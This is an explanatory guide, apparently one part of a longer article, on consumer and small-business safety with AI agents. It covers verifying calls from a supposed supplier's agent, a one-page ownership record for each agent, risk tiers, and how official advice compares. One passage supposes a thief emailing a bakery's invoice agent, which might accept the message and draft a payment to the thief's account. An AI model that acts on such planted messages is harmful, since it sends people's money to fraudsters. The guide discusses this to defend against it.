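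Whom an agent serves matters most when it gives advice. Lindsay Owens, a consumer-protection expert, told CBS News that shoppers who used Walmart's agent, Sparky, had baskets almost 40% larger than those of shoppers who browsed normally. People planning a big shop may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't prove that Sparky persuaded anyone to spend more, but it is still a reason to compare prices elsewhere. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* would require financial products to put the customer's financial interest ahead of the company's revenue, but it is only a proposal and isn't legally binding.

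Digital Transactions (2026) reports that, for requests about money, the credit-reporting company Experian suggests businesses may need to verify the person, the agent, the relationship between them, the agent's permissions and the context of the request. A business can't check all of this while the agent waits on the line, but one call to the person the agent claims to represent can confirm most of it, because that person can say whether the agent is theirs and what they asked it to do.

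The phone number has to come from somewhere other than the agent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warns that scammers can make caller ID display any name and number they want, and tells readers never to share a code their bank sent them. The security company Total Defense relays advice from two US agencies to use a contact method or phone number one already knows.

### A caller claiming to be a supplier's agent

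The owner of a small bakery gets a call from a pleasant voice that says it is her flour supplier's AI assistant. It correctly says that she owes $1,800 on Friday. It then says the supplier has changed banks, asks her to update the account number, and gives her a number to call to confirm.

The voice has said that it is an AI and whom it serves, but she has no proof of either. It knows about the invoice, but a thief could have read about that in somebody's email. It is asking her to send her money to a new account, and she may be unable to recover a payment sent to the wrong one.

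She should refuse for now, ignore the number the caller offered and call the one on an old invoice. If her time is worth $40 an hour, a five-minute call is worthwhile when the chance that the caller is a thief is more than about one in 540. An unexpected change of bank details is a common enough warning sign that the chance is well above that.

If the supplier confirms the change, she should enter the new number herself. If the supplier has never heard of the caller, she should warn her staff, since the caller may contact them next.

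Suppose the same caller had asked only whether Tuesday morning would suit her for a delivery. She could answer at once, because the worst result would be a wasted morning. If it asked to increase her order, she could first confirm that the supplier used such an agent, then let it add up to, say, two extra sacks a week. She doesn't have to decide whether to trust the caller in general.

Banks have much the same problem on a larger scale. Agents have been phoning their call centres, and the banks have trouble telling whether a customer authorised them, according to the National Law Review.

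### One page for each agent

A small organisation can lose track of its agents more easily than a household can, because one employee may connect an agent and another may give it more access. A single page for each agent would help. Here is one for an agent that the bakery uses for its own invoices:

| Entry | The bakery's invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager, who approved its access and checks its work every Monday; the head baker can also switch it off |
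| Purpose | Read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments for the manager to send |
| Access | The invoice mailbox; the supplier list, read-only; draft payments at the bank |
| Tier | Medium |
| Reassess when | Someone connects a new tool or account, the provider changes the model, the agent gets a new job or new kind of data, it attempts something forbidden, or six months pass |

The owner has to be a person. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, says agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, the country's competition authority, tells businesses they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal.

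The NCSC wants organisations to decide who owns an agent before they deploy it. Greenberg, writing for the technology site Digit, adds that the people responsible should be able to intervene. In a bakery, one person may have both responsibilities, so the page should name someone else who can stop the agent when she is on holiday.

The risk tier can be simple. An agent is low-risk if the firm could fix its worst possible result within a day, high-risk if that result could put the firm out of business or seriously harm someone outside it, and medium-risk otherwise. These boundaries are a matter of judgement. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk under them even if it had read-only access.

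The access entry also protects the bakery from the false supplier. If the thief emailed the invoice agent instead of phoning the owner, the agent might treat the message as genuine, but it couldn't change the account number on the list, which it can only read. Its draft payment might still contain the thief's number, so the bank or the accounting software should fill in the number from the list.

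Small firms that want more detail can use NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, which introduces an Australian and New Zealand guide to AI for small businesses. The guide has its own checklist and covers AI tools generally, including the risks of data leaks and weaknesses in suppliers' software.

### How published advice differs

Official advice includes the same main precautions as this checklist, which are to limit an agent's access, keep people in control of serious steps and be able to shut the agent down. The NCSC repeated all three in August 2026, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The advice and the checklist differ mostly in length, audience and how much risk to accept.

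PCPD has the most thorough list for people who install an agent themselves. Its 31 items, based on guidelines from China's cyber-security standards committee, run from choosing an agent to removing it. They include several precautions that the eight questions leave out, such as backing up important data, reviewing what the agent keeps in its long-term memory and removing unused skills. Someone running OpenClaw at home would do better with that list than with the eight questions. When an agent runs on the provider's computers, much of the list, such as securing internet-facing connections, is the provider's job.

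In February 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents at all, because users give them full access to their computers, as PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers* (2026) reports. Singapore's IMDA instead explains how to use OpenClaw with less access. The two positions are compatible for most households, since few people will set up a separate computer and a secure password store.

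Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide for organisations. The law firm Freshfields reports that it includes a "rule of 2", which, like Meta's, restricts combinations of three risk factors. The agency's ten tips for individuals, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Agency published guide on protecting privacy while using AI tools* (2026), cover AI tools in general and advise against uploading personal data. That is good advice for a chatbot, but an agent needs a name and an account number to pay an electricity bill.

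Consumer advice is better on money. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, recommends checking the bank's terms and giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. He also says American Express is the only card provider that covers an agent's mistaken purchases. ConsumerAffairs suggests using an agent only for research unless it offers both spending limits and approval of every purchase. But neither source's steps cover material from strangers, so a reader could follow them all and still give an agent access to her whole inbox.

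Experts also disagree about whether an agent should spend money at all. Lynette Owens, a consumer-education specialist, told CBS News that she would let an agent compare deals but not use her credit card. Bhargava would also let an agent do research, but never wire money. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 4,000 American adults, only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and only 15% with one applying for credit for them. The rule above is looser than Owens would like, because a firm $100 limit seems to address her worry that an agent could be tricked.

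The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask organisations to consider dropping low-value processes instead of automating them. A household could do the same by cancelling an unused subscription, which is safer than having an agent pay for it every month.

A more basic objection is that a checklist gives customers work that providers could do better. Two-thirds of the people in Consumer Reports' survey didn't realise that AI was already making financial decisions about them, so few of them would probably work through eight questions. A provider could answer five of the eight on the screen where a customer connects an account: what the agent can reach, whether it reads strangers' material, which steps need approval, how to stop it and who pays. The customer would then have to decide only what she wanted done, whether she could undo it and how much she could afford to lose.
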